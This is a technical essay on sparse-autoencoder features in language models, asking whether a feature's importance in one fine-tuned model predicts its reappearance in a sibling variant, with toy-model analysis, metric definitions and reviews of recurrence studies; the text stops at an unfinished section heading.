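# Does a feature's importance inside one model predict whether it reappears in a differently fine-tuned model?

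## What is being asked, and why the answer could go either way

Mechanistic interpretability explains what a neural network does by studying the computations inside it. Researchers in this field describe a network by its features, which are patterns of internal activity that each stand for one property of the input, such as a curve in an image or a legal citation in a page of text. A large network has far more features than anyone can examine, so researchers often choose the ones whose removal most damages the network's performance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that researchers have selected features this way to trace circuits (chains of connected features that carry out a computation) and to find the spurious cues that a classifier relies on, even though a feature's importance correlates only weakly with whether a second analysis of the same network finds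 it again.

Findings about a model's important features would be more useful if other models had the same features. Developers routinely fine-tune one model on different datasets to make several. The question is whether a feature that matters a lot in one of them is likely to exist in another.

### Features, dictionaries and fine-tuning

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations, which is a point in a space with one dimension per number. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues proposed that features correspond to directions in this space. The more strongly a feature is present in the input, the further the activations move along its direction, and when several features are present, their contributions add up.

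A feature's direction sometimes coincides with a single neuron, but often it does not. Olah and colleagues describe one neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Features in these nearly perpendicular directions interfere, since activating one looks a little like activating its neighbours. If features are sparse, meaning that each is active on few inputs, neighbours are rarely active together and there is little interference.

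To pull superposed features apart, researchers train a second, smaller network on the activations of the first. A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector h, computes a non-negative strength fᵢ for each of its features, and rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of directions:

ĥ = Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i, the vector which that feature adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Training minimises

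‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity constraint, which penalizes feature activity in proportion to its size, so the autoencoder learns to reconstruct each activation from a few features at a time. λ sets the size of the penalty. A newer type of autoencoder, called TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest feature strengths. The full set of learned features is the dictionary. For example, *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) trained dictionaries of 24,576 features on activations of 768 dimensions.

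A dictionary only approximates the full set of features in a network. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) points out that the largest dictionary Anthropic trained on its Claude 3 Sonnet model had around 34 million features, and that Anthropic thought a complete set would be orders of magnitude larger. So when a feature of one network has no match in another network's dictionary, the second network may lack the feature, or its dictionary may have missed it.

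Fine-tuning means training an existing network further, usually on a narrower dataset or towards a different objective. This changes the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its computations. The original network is called the base model, and two models fine-tuned differently from the same base are called sibling variants.

### The universality claim

Universality is the claim that different networks learn the same features. Olah and colleagues proposed it as the last of three deliberately speculative claims: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They had found curve detectors, and units that respond to fine detail on one side of an image patch and coarse detail on the other, in four image networks of different design and in networks trained on photographs of places. They called this evidence anecdotal. They also warned that a detector for fur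 and a detector for dog bodies could fire on nearly the same images and still be importantly different features. If the claim held in its strongest sense, they wrote, researchers might compile a "periodic table of visual features". If it was mostly false, researchers would have to focus on a handful of models that mattered to society and hope that these stopped changing every year.

Later work distinguishes strong and weak versions of the universality claim but does not define them consistently. Ronge and colleagues, following Bereska and Gavves's *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), describe a strong version in which all networks necessarily converge on the same fundamental units, and a weak version in which features depend on the task, the data and the architecture, so that networks similar in these respects develop similar features. Yet Bereska and Gavves's own formal statement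 of strong universality covers only networks "trained on similar tasks and data distributions", and requires the same core features to arise in every one of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines weak universality as shared algorithms and strong universality as shared internal representations. Ronge and colleagues' distinction between all networks and similar networks is the useful one for fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning changes the data and often the task, but not the architecture.

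Strong and weak universality lead to different expectations about importance. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a critique of strong universality, argues that it assumes a single best representation of the world. On that assumption, all networks should share the dimensions that capture the world's real structure, and anything they don't share is noise or error. We would then expect the features a network depends on most to be the shared ones. Weak universality does not imply this when networks are trained on different data.

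The evidence so far favours something in between. Bereska and Gavves found support for the weak version but not the strong, citing *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023). Chughtai and colleagues trained small networks to combine the elements of mathematical groups, the simplest case being adding hours on a clock face. They could list the whole family of features that networks learn on this task, but which of these a given network learned, and in what order, was arbitrary. For larger networks, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes a general trend towards similar representations, though its extent is uncertain and depends heavily on how one measures similarity. If networks draw on the same family of features but differ in which ones they learn, it is worth knowing whether anything measurable in one network predicts which features another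 will learn.

### The question, stated exactly

If one base model is fine-tuned into two variants, A for help with programming and B for drafting contracts, A's features can be ranked by importance or by generality. Each feature can then be checked for a match in B's dictionary by some stated criterion, such as having a decoder direction that points nearly the same way. The question is whether features near the top of the ranking have a higher sharing rate (the fraction with a match in B) than features further down.

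The overall match rate can't answer this question, because A and B started from identical weights. They therefore share a coordinate system, which may be enough to give much of A's dictionary counterparts in B. If 90% of A's features have a match, including 90% of the 50 most important, then importance doesn't predict whether a feature is shared. If the rate is 20% overall but 60% among the top 50, importance is informative even though most features are not shared.

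One feature can also be more important than another but less general. Importance is how much a feature matters inside one model, using a measure such as how far the model's loss (its average error) rises when a researcher ablates the feature by setting its activation to zero. Generality is the breadth of inputs or tasks on which the feature has an effect. For example, a model might handle ten kinds of text, including computer code, in equal amounts. One feature tracks open brackets in code, and ablating it raises the loss on code by 0.50 and changes nothing elsewhere. Another marks the start of a sentence, and ablating it raises the loss by 0.02 on all ten kinds. Averaged over all the text, the rise is 0.05 for the bracket feature and 0.02 for the sentence feature, so the bracket feature is more important but much less general. If code made up 2% of the text instead of 10%, the bracket feature's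 average would fall to 0.01, below the sentence feature's, even though the model had not changed.

### Why importance might predict reappearance

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a network simple enough to show how a shortage of dimensions sorts features. The input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m dimensions, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to recover it:

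h = Wx,  x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The column Wᵢ is the direction for feature i, and its length shows whether the network represents that feature at all. Training minimises, over many inputs,

L = Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

where the experimenter sets the importance Iᵢ of each feature in advance. An error on a feature with importance 1 costs ten times as much as the same error on a feature with importance 0.1, so when space runs short the cheapest features to give up are the unimportant ones.

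Without the ReLU, the network keeps exactly the m most important features and discards the others. With the ReLU and dense features the outcome is the same, so a network with five features and two dimensions stores the top two. As the features become sparser, the less important ones begin to share dimensions, often in pairs that point in opposite directions. This superposition only gradually reaches the most important features. Elhage and colleagues also varied the importance of a single extra feature from a tenth to ten times that of the feature it competed with. Depending on that ratio and on the sparsity, the network ignored the extra feature, stored it in superposition or gave it a dimension of its own, and it switched abruptly between these outcomes.

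In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, an audit of sparse autoencoders, the independent researcher Bal (2026) rebuilt this model from scratch. In one configuration, the model had to represent 32 features in 8 dimensions, with a sparsity of 0.95 and importances that fell by a tenth at each step (Iᵢ = 0.9ⁱ). The code did not specify which features to drop, but training dropped the 10 least important, shrinking their columns almost to zero, and the model represented the other 22 well. The highest-ranked dropped feature was about a tenth as important as the top feature (0.9²² ≈ 0.098).

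A second network that starts from a different seed (random starting point) but trains on the same importances is subject to the same trade-offs, so it should leave out roughly the same features. High importance in the first network would then predict presence in the second, with real doubt only for features near the cut-off.

That argument depends on the set-up in several ways. The experimenter gives both networks the same list of importances. If a network has room for every feature, importance doesn't affect which features it represents. All features in these runs are also equally sparse, so a feature's assigned importance is proportional to the importance that ablation would measure. Zeroing a perfectly reconstructed feature, if nothing else is disturbed, adds Iᵢ(1 − S)/3 to the expected loss, which is the same multiple of Iᵢ for every feature. In a language model, some features fire constantly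 and others once in a million words, and an ablation score combines how often a feature is active with how much it matters when it is. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what to generalise from their model to real networks.

Fine-tuning starts from a trained network, so whether a feature appears afterward depends on whether it survives further training as well as on whether training creates it. Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, followed individual features through a sequence of synthetic tasks. They measured each feature's strength (the length of its vector) and its overlap with other features, and fitted an equation for how strength changes over time. Features that were both weak and heavily overlapped suffered the largest losses, while strong features held steady even when they overlapped with others. In the toy model, important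 features tend to get long vectors and the least crowded dimensions. Together, these results suggest that important features should be the most likely to survive fine-tuning.

I would not lean on it too hard.

The tasks used separate sets of equally sparse features, and every training step included stored examples from earlier tasks, which ordinary fine-tuning may not do. Strength also describes how a network encodes a feature, and Wasilewski and colleagues did not measure how much each feature mattered to performance.

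### Why it might not

In the toy model, a feature's importance depends on the loss, which in turn depends on the data used to compute it. Fine-tuning replaces that data, so a feature that was useful on general web text may be of little use on contracts. A's ranking reflects A's data, which B was not trained on.

A second reason concerns the updates themselves. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, analysed a model that predicts a label y by reading features off an activation vector: ŷ = wᵀ Σᵢ fᵢφᵢ, where φᵢ is the vector of feature i, fᵢ its activation and w the readout. With a squared-error loss and step size η, one training example moves the feature's vector by

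Δφᵢ = −η (ŷ − y) fᵢ w

The factor fᵢ does most of the work. If a feature is never active on the new task's data, fᵢ is always zero and its vector stays put, however important or unimportant it used to be. An active feature, by contrast, moves whenever the prediction is wrong. Averaged over the new task, the movement is

−η (Σⱼ γⱼcᵢⱼ − βᵢ) w

where γⱼ is how strongly the readout relies on feature j, cᵢⱼ is how much features i and j are active together, and βᵢ is how well feature i predicts the new labels. The worst case is a feature that both tasks activate but that pushes their answers in opposite directions. Weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, is an exception to the protection of inactive features, because it makes them fade too.

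This applies most directly to generality. A feature that is active on almost every kind of text will be active in almost any fine-tuning set, so it will be updated in both A and B, possibly in different directions. A narrow feature that neither set activates gets no updates and can survive in both. But being active during fine-tuning does not necessarily damage a feature. In Masip and colleagues' analysis, features that the old and new tasks use in the same way are preserved. A sentence-boundary feature, for example, may do the same job in code comments and in contracts.

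Masip and colleagues also trained a small but real image network on five pairs of image classes in turn. They tracked the five most important features of each task with a crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder trained on several models at once with a separate decoder for each. These features stayed active throughout, but their vectors tended to grow while the network learned their task and shrink afterwards, despite their importance to it. The case study followed only top-ranked features, so it doesn't show whether the vectors of less important ones shrank by more or by less.

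### One base, two objectives

The same starting importances can lead to different features after fine-tuning. Suppose a linear toy model has six equally variable features and room for three, so training to the optimum keeps the three with the largest weights. Fine-tuning for programming (A) or for contracts (B) multiplies each base weight by a different factor.

| Feature | Base weight | Weight in A | Weight in B |
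|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence boundary | 1.0 (kept) | × 1 = 1.0 (kept) | × 1 = 1.0 (kept) |
| Open bracket | 0.8 (kept) | × 2 = 1.6 (kept) | × 0.25 = 0.2 |
| Variable name | 0.6 (kept) | × 2 = 1.2 (kept) | × 0.25 = 0.15 |
| Polite phrasing | 0.5 | × 0.5 = 0.25 | × 1 = 0.5 |
| Legal citation | 0.3 | × 0.5 = 0.15 | × 4 = 1.2 (kept) |
| Calendar date | 0.2 | × 1 = 0.2 | × 4 = 0.8 (kept) |

A's two most important features are missing from B. Of the three features A kept, only the least important reappears. The base model's ranking predicts this better, since its top feature survives in both variants. A's ranking partly reflects A's own fine-tuning objective, which B does not share.

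The closer two features are in importance, the less reweighting it takes to reverse their order. If feature i is more important than feature j, fine-tuning reverses their order only if it multiplies j's weight, relative to i's, by more than Iᵢ/Iⱼ. In Bal's configuration, the top feature is about ten times as important as the first dropped one, while the last surviving feature is only 1.1 times as important. Mild fine-tuning would therefore reorder features near the cut-off without displacing those at the top, but fine-tuning that shifts relative weights tenfold could displace even the top feature.

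The table also relies on training reaching the new optimum, but fine-tuning often stops well short of it. If contracts contain almost no code, the bracket feature in B receives almost no updates, and without much weight decay it may stay much as it was in the base model, even though B doesn't use it. A's most important feature would then reappear in B for a reason unrelated to its importance.

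## How importance and reappearance are measured

The example above gave each feature its weight in advance. In real networks, researchers have to estimate a feature's importance from how the network behaves on a sample of text. They also have to decide what counts as the same feature in another model. Both choices affect whether importance appears to predict reappearance.

### Importance and generality inside one model

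The simplest measures need only a record of when a feature is active. Let fᵢ(x) be the strength of feature i on token x (a word or part of a word), in a sample of N tokens. Activation frequency is the fraction of tokens on which the feature is active:

Fᵢ = (1/N) Σₓ 1[fᵢ(x) > ε]

The term 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it doesn't, and ε is a cut-off close to zero. Mean activation takes strength into account:

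Mᵢ = (1/N) Σₓ fᵢ(x)

A feature with strength 10 on 1% of tokens has the same mean activation, 0.1, as one with strength 0.1 on every token. Mean activation Mᵢ depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Doubling the length of the decoder direction dᵢ and halving fᵢ leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves Mᵢ. Researchers avoid this by fixing every decoder direction at length 1, or by multiplying Mᵢ by ‖dᵢ‖.

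Neither a feature's frequency nor its activation size depends on what the network does with the feature. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict the side effects of steering a model by adding a feature's decoder direction to its activations. Steering can have inconsistent effects across contexts and can disturb unrelated features. In all four language models, a set of other statistics predicted these problems better than frequency or activation size did. The set included how crowded a feature's decoder direction is and how directly it affects the output.

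Frequency also doesn't show where a feature should fire but doesn't. A legal-citation feature that fires on 2% of tokens might fire on every citation in the sample or only some of them. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new passages resembling the ones that activate a feature, then counted how often the feature fired on them. Of 1,347 features in Gemma 2 2B that scored well for interpretability, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages. Across all the features tested, this response rate had almost no correlation with frequency (−0.06).

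Reconstruction contribution is how much worse the autoencoder rebuilds the activations without the feature. Removing feature i takes fᵢdᵢ out of the reconstruction ĥ, so the squared error rises on average by

Rᵢ = (1/N) Σₓ [fᵢ²‖dᵢ‖² + 2fᵢ dᵢ·(h − ĥ)]

The first term measures how much was lost, and the second adjusts for whether the feature was too weak or too strong to begin with.

A feature can contribute a lot to the activations and still have little effect on the output. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, raised this as an objection to standard sparse autoencoders. They replaced the reconstruction error in the training objective with a measure of change in the network's output, minimising

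KL(ŷ, y) + φ Σᵢ fᵢ

Here y is the network's original probabilities for the next token, and ŷ is its probabilities when ĥ replaces h. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two differ, and φ sets the sparsity penalty. Braun and colleagues kept the network's weights fixed. Midway through GPT-2 small, a standard dictionary that raised the loss by 0.145 used about 69 active features per token, while an end-to-end dictionary that raised it by 0.144 used about 28. Many features in the standard dictionary therefore contributed more to the reconstruction than to the network's predictions.

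The end-to-end dictionary's reconstructions led to activations in later layers that were quite different from the original network's. The dictionary could have been reaching the right output through computations that the original network doesn't use. When Braun and colleagues added a penalty on errors in the later layers, those activations moved much closer to the original ones, and the dictionary needed about 37 active features per token.

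Loss increase under ablation measures importance for the output directly:

Iᵢ = (1/N) Σₓ [L(ĥ − fᵢdᵢ) − L(ĥ)]

L(·) is the loss when the network continues from the activation in brackets. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses this definition. The baseline is the network running on the complete reconstruction, so any increase in loss caused by the autoencoder itself doesn't count towards a feature's importance.

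Ablating one feature at a time understates the importance of features that duplicate each other. If either of two features is enough to predict a closing bracket, removing just one has almost no effect on the prediction. The result also depends on what replaces the feature. An always-active feature may never be zero, so some researchers substitute values drawn from the feature's own activations instead. In GPT-2, when researchers substituted these values at every token, 4% of the 50 features ranked most important had a match in dictionaries trained from other seeds, compared with 83% when they substituted values only where the feature was active.

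Ablation needs a separate run of the network for each feature, which is slow for a dictionary of millions. Gradient attribution approximates it for all features at once. Ablation moves the activation by −fᵢdᵢ, so if the loss changed in a straight line, it would rise by

Gᵢ = −(1/N) Σₓ fᵢ (∇L · dᵢ)

where ∇L is the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the activation moves in each direction. The approximation is poor when the network is already confident. Suppose the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the margin in favour of the right answer, and one feature supplies the whole of a margin of 10. Removing it raises the loss by 0.69. The loss curve is almost flat at z = 10, however, so gradient attribution puts the rise at about 0.0005.

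All of these scores average over one sample of text. To measure generality, a researcher can compute the ablation score separately on T tasks or kinds of text and take the fraction on which it exceeds a threshold τ:

Bᵢ = (1/T) Σₜ 1[Iᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾ > τ]

With τ = 0.01, the sentence feature from the earlier example (0.02 on all ten kinds of text) has a breadth of 1.0, and the bracket feature (0.50 on code alone) has a breadth of 0.1. With τ = 0.03, the sentence feature's breadth drops to 0, so the bracket feature ranks as more general. The effective number of tasks, (Σₜ Iᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾)² / Σₜ (Iᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾)², needs no threshold. It is 10 for the sentence feature and 1 for the bracket feature, but it would also be 10 for a feature with equally negligible effects on all ten kinds of text. Both measures depend on how the researcher divides the text into tasks. Splitting code into three programming languages could triple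 the number of tasks on which the bracket feature matters.

### How stable a ranking is within one model

If a model's importance ranking changes with the input text, some of the disagreement between two fine-tuned models may not be due to fine-tuning. Two 2026 studies held the model fixed and compared rankings across datasets, and their results seem to support opposite conclusions.

In *Follow the Features*, Swift and Psounis (2026) looked for small, useful subsets of instruction-tuning data, the example requests and responses that teach a model to follow instructions. They ran two such datasets, UltraChat and Alpaca, through Gemma 3 12B and ranked the 65,536 features of a single dictionary separately for each dataset. They scored each feature's importance as Mᵢ‖dᵢ‖ divided by the entropy of its non-zero activations, which measures how much those activations vary. Common, strong and steady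 features therefore rank highest.

They compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation. This replaces each score with its position in the order and then correlates the positions, so identical orders give 1, unrelated orders give about 0 and reversed orders give −1. Across the whole dictionary the correlation was 0.91, but the overlap among the top features varied a good deal:

| Top features compared | Fraction on both lists |
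|---|---|
| 10 | 100% |
| 50 | 66% |
| 100 | 45% |
| 200 | 26.5% |
| 1,000 | 64.3% |

The correlation can be high even when the overlap is low, because a drop from 150th place to 400th is tiny in a list of 65,536 but takes a feature out of the top 200. Even an overlap of 26.5% is far above chance, since two random sets of 200 features would share less than one on average.

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, looked for the features that make a model reason step by step. They measured each feature's mean activation at the first step of the model's answer under two prompts, one asking for step-by-step reasoning and one asking for a direct answer. They defined a feature's importance as the size of the difference between the two means. They ranked features separately on school mathematics problems (GSM8K),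 graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and logic puzzles (BBH), then compared the top 25 from each using Jaccard similarity, the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. The similarity was 0.11 for mathematics and science (equivalent to 5 shared features), 0.09 for mathematics and logic (4), and 0.28 for science and logic (11).

Part of the gap between the studies comes from the choice of statistic. In Swift and Psounis's study, the top 200 features have a Jaccard score of only 0.15, which is within He and colleagues' range. But the top 50 score 0.49 and the top 10 score 1, so the statistic doesn't explain the whole gap.

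The definitions of importance probably account for much of the rest. A feature with a mean activation of 10 under both prompts would rank high on Swift and Psounis's score but get zero on He and colleagues' score, because the subtraction removes whatever the prompts have in common. Swift and Psounis's top four features were the same on both datasets, and the available descriptions concern possessives, quotation marks and numbers, which appear in almost any kind of text. These descriptions are uncertain because the public database had example activations for only one of the four features.

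The datasets and the amount of averaging differ too. UltraChat and Alpaca both consist of general requests and responses, while mathematics, science and logic questions each require different knowledge. He and colleagues also used only one step per answer, so their results may be noisier. Neither study varied these factors one at a time.

Features can be useful elsewhere even when the lists they appear on overlap little. When He and colleagues steered models with features found on the science questions, the models improved on mathematics and logic, but not on the science questions themselves.

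Both comparisons used the same model and dictionary throughout, so every feature was always present and only the rankings changed. If a researcher ranked model A's features on code and model B's on contracts, a third of the top 50 in one list could be missing from the other just because the text differed. Rankings of fine-tuned models are comparable only if they come from the same text, and preferably from several samples of it.

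### Criteria for reappearance

The most common criterion compares decoder directions. For feature i in A's dictionary, it takes the most similar direction in B's:

cᵢ = maxⱼ cos(dᵢ, d′ⱼ)

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* counts a feature as shared if cᵢ is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. This threshold is well above chance, because in a space of 768 dimensions even the closest of 24,576 random directions would usually have a cosine below 0.2.

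Several features in A can match the same feature in B under this rule. If A has three near-copies of a feature and B has one, best cosine can count three matches. One-to-one matching counts only one, because it gives each feature a different partner, using the Hungarian algorithm to maximize the sum of the cosines. Between dictionaries of equal size, every feature gets a partner, even if the match is poor, so a threshold is still necessary. For the top 50 features in GPT-2, the choice between the two methods changed the sharing rate by less than 0.3 percentage points.

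Comparing directions makes sense only if both models use the same coordinate system, as sibling variants do. Independently trained networks need not share one. Activation correlation doesn't require shared coordinates. The researcher runs both models on the same text and correlates fᵢ(x) with f′ⱼ(x) across tokens. However, two features can fire together and still represent different properties, as with Olah and colleagues' detectors for fur and dog bodies.

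A stricter criterion is whether an intervention transfers. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, ablated a feature in an image network, then separately ablated its one-to-one match from a second dictionary, and compared the changes in the network's output. If δ is the change from the original ablation and δ′ the change from the matched one, the error is

E = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

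summed over a set of images. A pair passes if E is at most 0.25, so a match that causes the right change at half the size only just passes. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the network, the layer and the size of the dictionary. In the worst case, 208 of 512 pairs failed even though the cosines of their decoder directions, and of the encoder directions that determine when a feature fires, were all above 0.7.

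Li's analysis of the layer where the ablation takes place helps to explain why a cosine of 0.7 isn't enough. The same error, computed from what the two features add to that layer, is

1 + r² − 2rcg

where c is the cosine of the decoder directions, g is the cosine of the two features' activations across tokens, and r is the size of the match's activations relative to the original's. Suppose c is 0.7 and the features fire in exactly the same pattern, so that g is 1. The error is then smallest at r = 0.7, where it is 0.51, twice Li's tolerance. Getting down to 0.25 takes a decoder cosine of at least 0.87, even with perfect agreement in when the features fire. Applying the 0.25 limit at this layer gave the wrong prediction for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each of Li's three main settings.

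A high decoder cosine alone can also mislead. As a check, Li made copies of the dictionaries in which each feature kept its decoder direction but took another feature's encoder. The decoder cosines were exactly 1, but none of the 640 pairs passed.

Li's test used the same network on both sides of the comparison. Sibling variants differ in their later layers as well, so removing the same feature from each may have different effects. A failed transfer between siblings therefore doesn't by itself show that one of them lacks the feature.

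### Using one dictionary for two models

All the criteria so far compare separately trained dictionaries, which can differ even when the network is the same. One way to avoid this problem is to train a dictionary on the base model and apply it, frozen, to a fine-tuned variant. A base feature counts as persisting if it still fires on the same text with similar strength.

A frozen dictionary cannot reveal new features. Suppose fine-tuning adds a feature with direction u, so that an activation h becomes h + su when the new feature has strength s. The encoder computes each old feature's strength from wᵢ·h + bᵢ, setting negative values to zero, where wᵢ is the feature's encoder direction and bᵢ a constant. On the new activation this becomes

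wᵢ·h + bᵢ + s(wᵢ·u)

If u is at right angles to every wᵢ, no feature's strength changes and all of su ends up in the reconstruction error. If u overlaps with some wᵢ, old features become stronger or weaker, and the researcher may conclude that fine-tuning altered them. The dictionary contains the same directions in either case. A larger reconstruction error suggests that something is missing but doesn't identify it.

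For example, suppose a base model has 1,000 features, all in its dictionary. Variant A keeps 900 and gains 300. The frozen dictionary gives a persistence rate of 90%, but it lacks a quarter of A's 1,200 features. Those 300 may include some of A's most important features, since fine-tuning created them for A's task. A frozen dictionary can also miss a feature that survived. If fine-tuning shifts the activations so that wᵢ·h + bᵢ no longer rises above zero, the feature appears inactive even though the model still uses its direction.

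A crosscoder can represent new features, because it learns from both models. It computes a single strength fᵢ for each feature from the two sets of activations and uses it in both reconstructions:

ĥᴬ = Σᵢ fᵢdᵢᴬ,  ĥᴮ = Σᵢ fᵢdᵢᴮ

The decoder-norm ratio compares the lengths of the two directions:

qᵢ = ‖dᵢᴮ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

A ratio near 0 suggests that only A has the feature, a ratio near 1 that only B does, and a ratio near 0.5 that both do. The two decoder vectors can have the same length but point in different directions, so a ratio near 0.5 also requires checking their cosine similarity. A ratio near 0 or 1 isn't conclusive either, because the sparsity penalty can shrink one model's decoder vector even when both models have the feature.

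### Comparing the top features with the rest

The last step is to choose how to relate each feature's importance score to whether it reappears. Suppose A's dictionary has 1,000 features, of which 600 reappear in B, including 45 of the 50 most important.

| | Reappear | Do not reappear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50 | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Other features | 555 | 395 | 950 |
| All features | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

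The base rate is 60% and the rate for the top 50 is 90%, which is 1.5 times as high. A random 50 would include about 30 that reappear, give or take three or four, so 45 would be very unlikely by chance. This calculation treats features as independent, which overstates the evidence if the top 50 contains near-copies that all match the same feature in B. The highest possible ratio is 1.67 when 60% of all features reappear and 1.11 when 90% do, so ratios from studies with different base rates aren't directly comparable.

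The correlation between being in the top 50 and reappearing looks much less impressive. For two yes-or-no properties it is

(45 × 395 − 5 × 555) / √(50 × 950 × 600 × 400) ≈ 0.14

The figure is low mostly because the top 50 features make up only 5% of the dictionary, so they can explain little of the variation across all 1,000 features. Even if all 50 reappeared, the correlation would be only 0.19.

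Rank correlation uses the full order of importance, correlating each feature's position with a 1 if the feature reappears and a 0 if it doesn't. If reappearance is unrelated to the order within the top 50 and to the order among the other 950, the features that reappear rank only about 31 places higher on average than those that don't, and the rank correlation is 0.05.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen feature that reappears ranks above a randomly chosen feature that doesn't. A useless ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Here it is

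½ + ½(45/600 − 5/400) ≈ 0.53

Most random pairs include no top-50 feature, and for those pairs the ranking is no better than chance. Unlike the ratio, AUROC has the same maximum at any base rate.

A different pattern can reverse the conclusion. Suppose 600 features still reappear, but the reappearance rate falls steadily from 70% at the top of the ranking to 50% at the bottom.

| | Advantage confined to the top 50 | Steady decline |
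|---|---|---|
| Top 50 that reappear | 45 | about 35 |
| Ratio to base rate | 1.5 | 1.16 |
| Correlation with being in the top 50 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Rank correlation over all features | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| AUROC | 0.53 | 0.57 |

Importance predicts reappearance better across the whole dictionary under the steady decline, but better for the top 50 features under the other pattern. For a researcher who plans to study only a few dozen features, the most important comparison is between the top group's reappearance rate and the base rate.

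The two kinds of statistic can have opposite signs. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports rank correlations of 0.11 to 0.19 between importance and reappearance across seeds, calculated over all features in each of ten models. In seven of those models, the 50 most important features reappeared less often than the average feature.

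## Retraining the dictionary on an unchanged network

When a feature of model A has no match in the dictionary of its sibling B, the cause may be fine-tuning or the way the dictionaries were trained. A simple check is to train a second dictionary on A from a new seed. The network is unchanged, so any difference between A's two dictionaries comes from dictionary training. If the feature is missing from A's second dictionary too, its absence from B's dictionary isn't evidence that fine-tuning removed it.

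### How many features recur

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries that differed only in their random seed. Only about 30% of features recurred on one layer of Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per dictionary, and 42% recurred on a layer of Pythia 160M, with 32,768. They matched features one to one, once by decoder direction and once by encoder direction, and counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. Taking the best cosine instead barely changed the result.

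Even across nine dictionaries of Pythia 160M trained from different seeds, about 35% of the features in any one dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these features were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and a written description predicted its activity well (0.865 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the feature paired with it in a second dictionary pointed in a nearly unrelated direction.

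The sharing rate fell as dictionaries grew and as k, the number of features active at once, increased, but it rose with longer training. Dictionaries trained with a sparsity penalty shared more features than TopK dictionaries.

Activation frequency had no simple relationship with recurrence. The features that fired most often recurred in all eight other dictionaries, and those that fired least often recurred in none. Between these extremes, many features that didn't recur in any other dictionary fired more often than features that recurred in all eight.

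### The most important features recur least often

Unlike Paulo and Belrose, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* ranked features by their effect on the network's output. The study covered ten language models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 70B. For most of them, it trained five TopK dictionaries on a middle layer, using 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text. Each dictionary had four times as many features as the layer has dimensions, with k set to 64. The study used the ablation score and the best-cosine threshold of 0.7 described earlier.

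In GPT-2, Qwen 2.5 7B and the three largest Pythia models, the 50 most important features had sharing rates of 5–11%, compared with 47–63% for the whole dictionary. The study's full table gives a slightly wider range for the top 50, 4–13%. Both Llama models showed a smaller gap in the same direction, Pythia 70M showed almost no gap, and the two Gemma models showed a gap in the opposite direction.

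| Sharing rate (%) | Top 10 | Top 50 | Top 150 | Top 300 | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10.0 | 5.5 | 45.8 | 60.1 | 46.6 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 20.0 | 6.0 | 52.8 | 69.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.0 | 6.0 | 39.0 | 62.0 | 47.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 39.5 | 63.2 | 73.1 | 66.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 97.5 | 92.0 | 90.2 | 84.4 | 58.1 |

The rank correlation between importance and recurrence is still weakly positive over all features because those ranked just below the top 50 recur often. In the table, 5.5% of GPT-2's top 50 features recur and 60.1% of its top 300 do, so the features ranked 51st to 300th must recur at a rate of about 71%, well above the 46.6% for the whole dictionary. Importance therefore predicts recurrence in GPT-2 except at the very top of the ranking, which contains the features researchers usually examine.

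### Why one dominant direction has many decompositions

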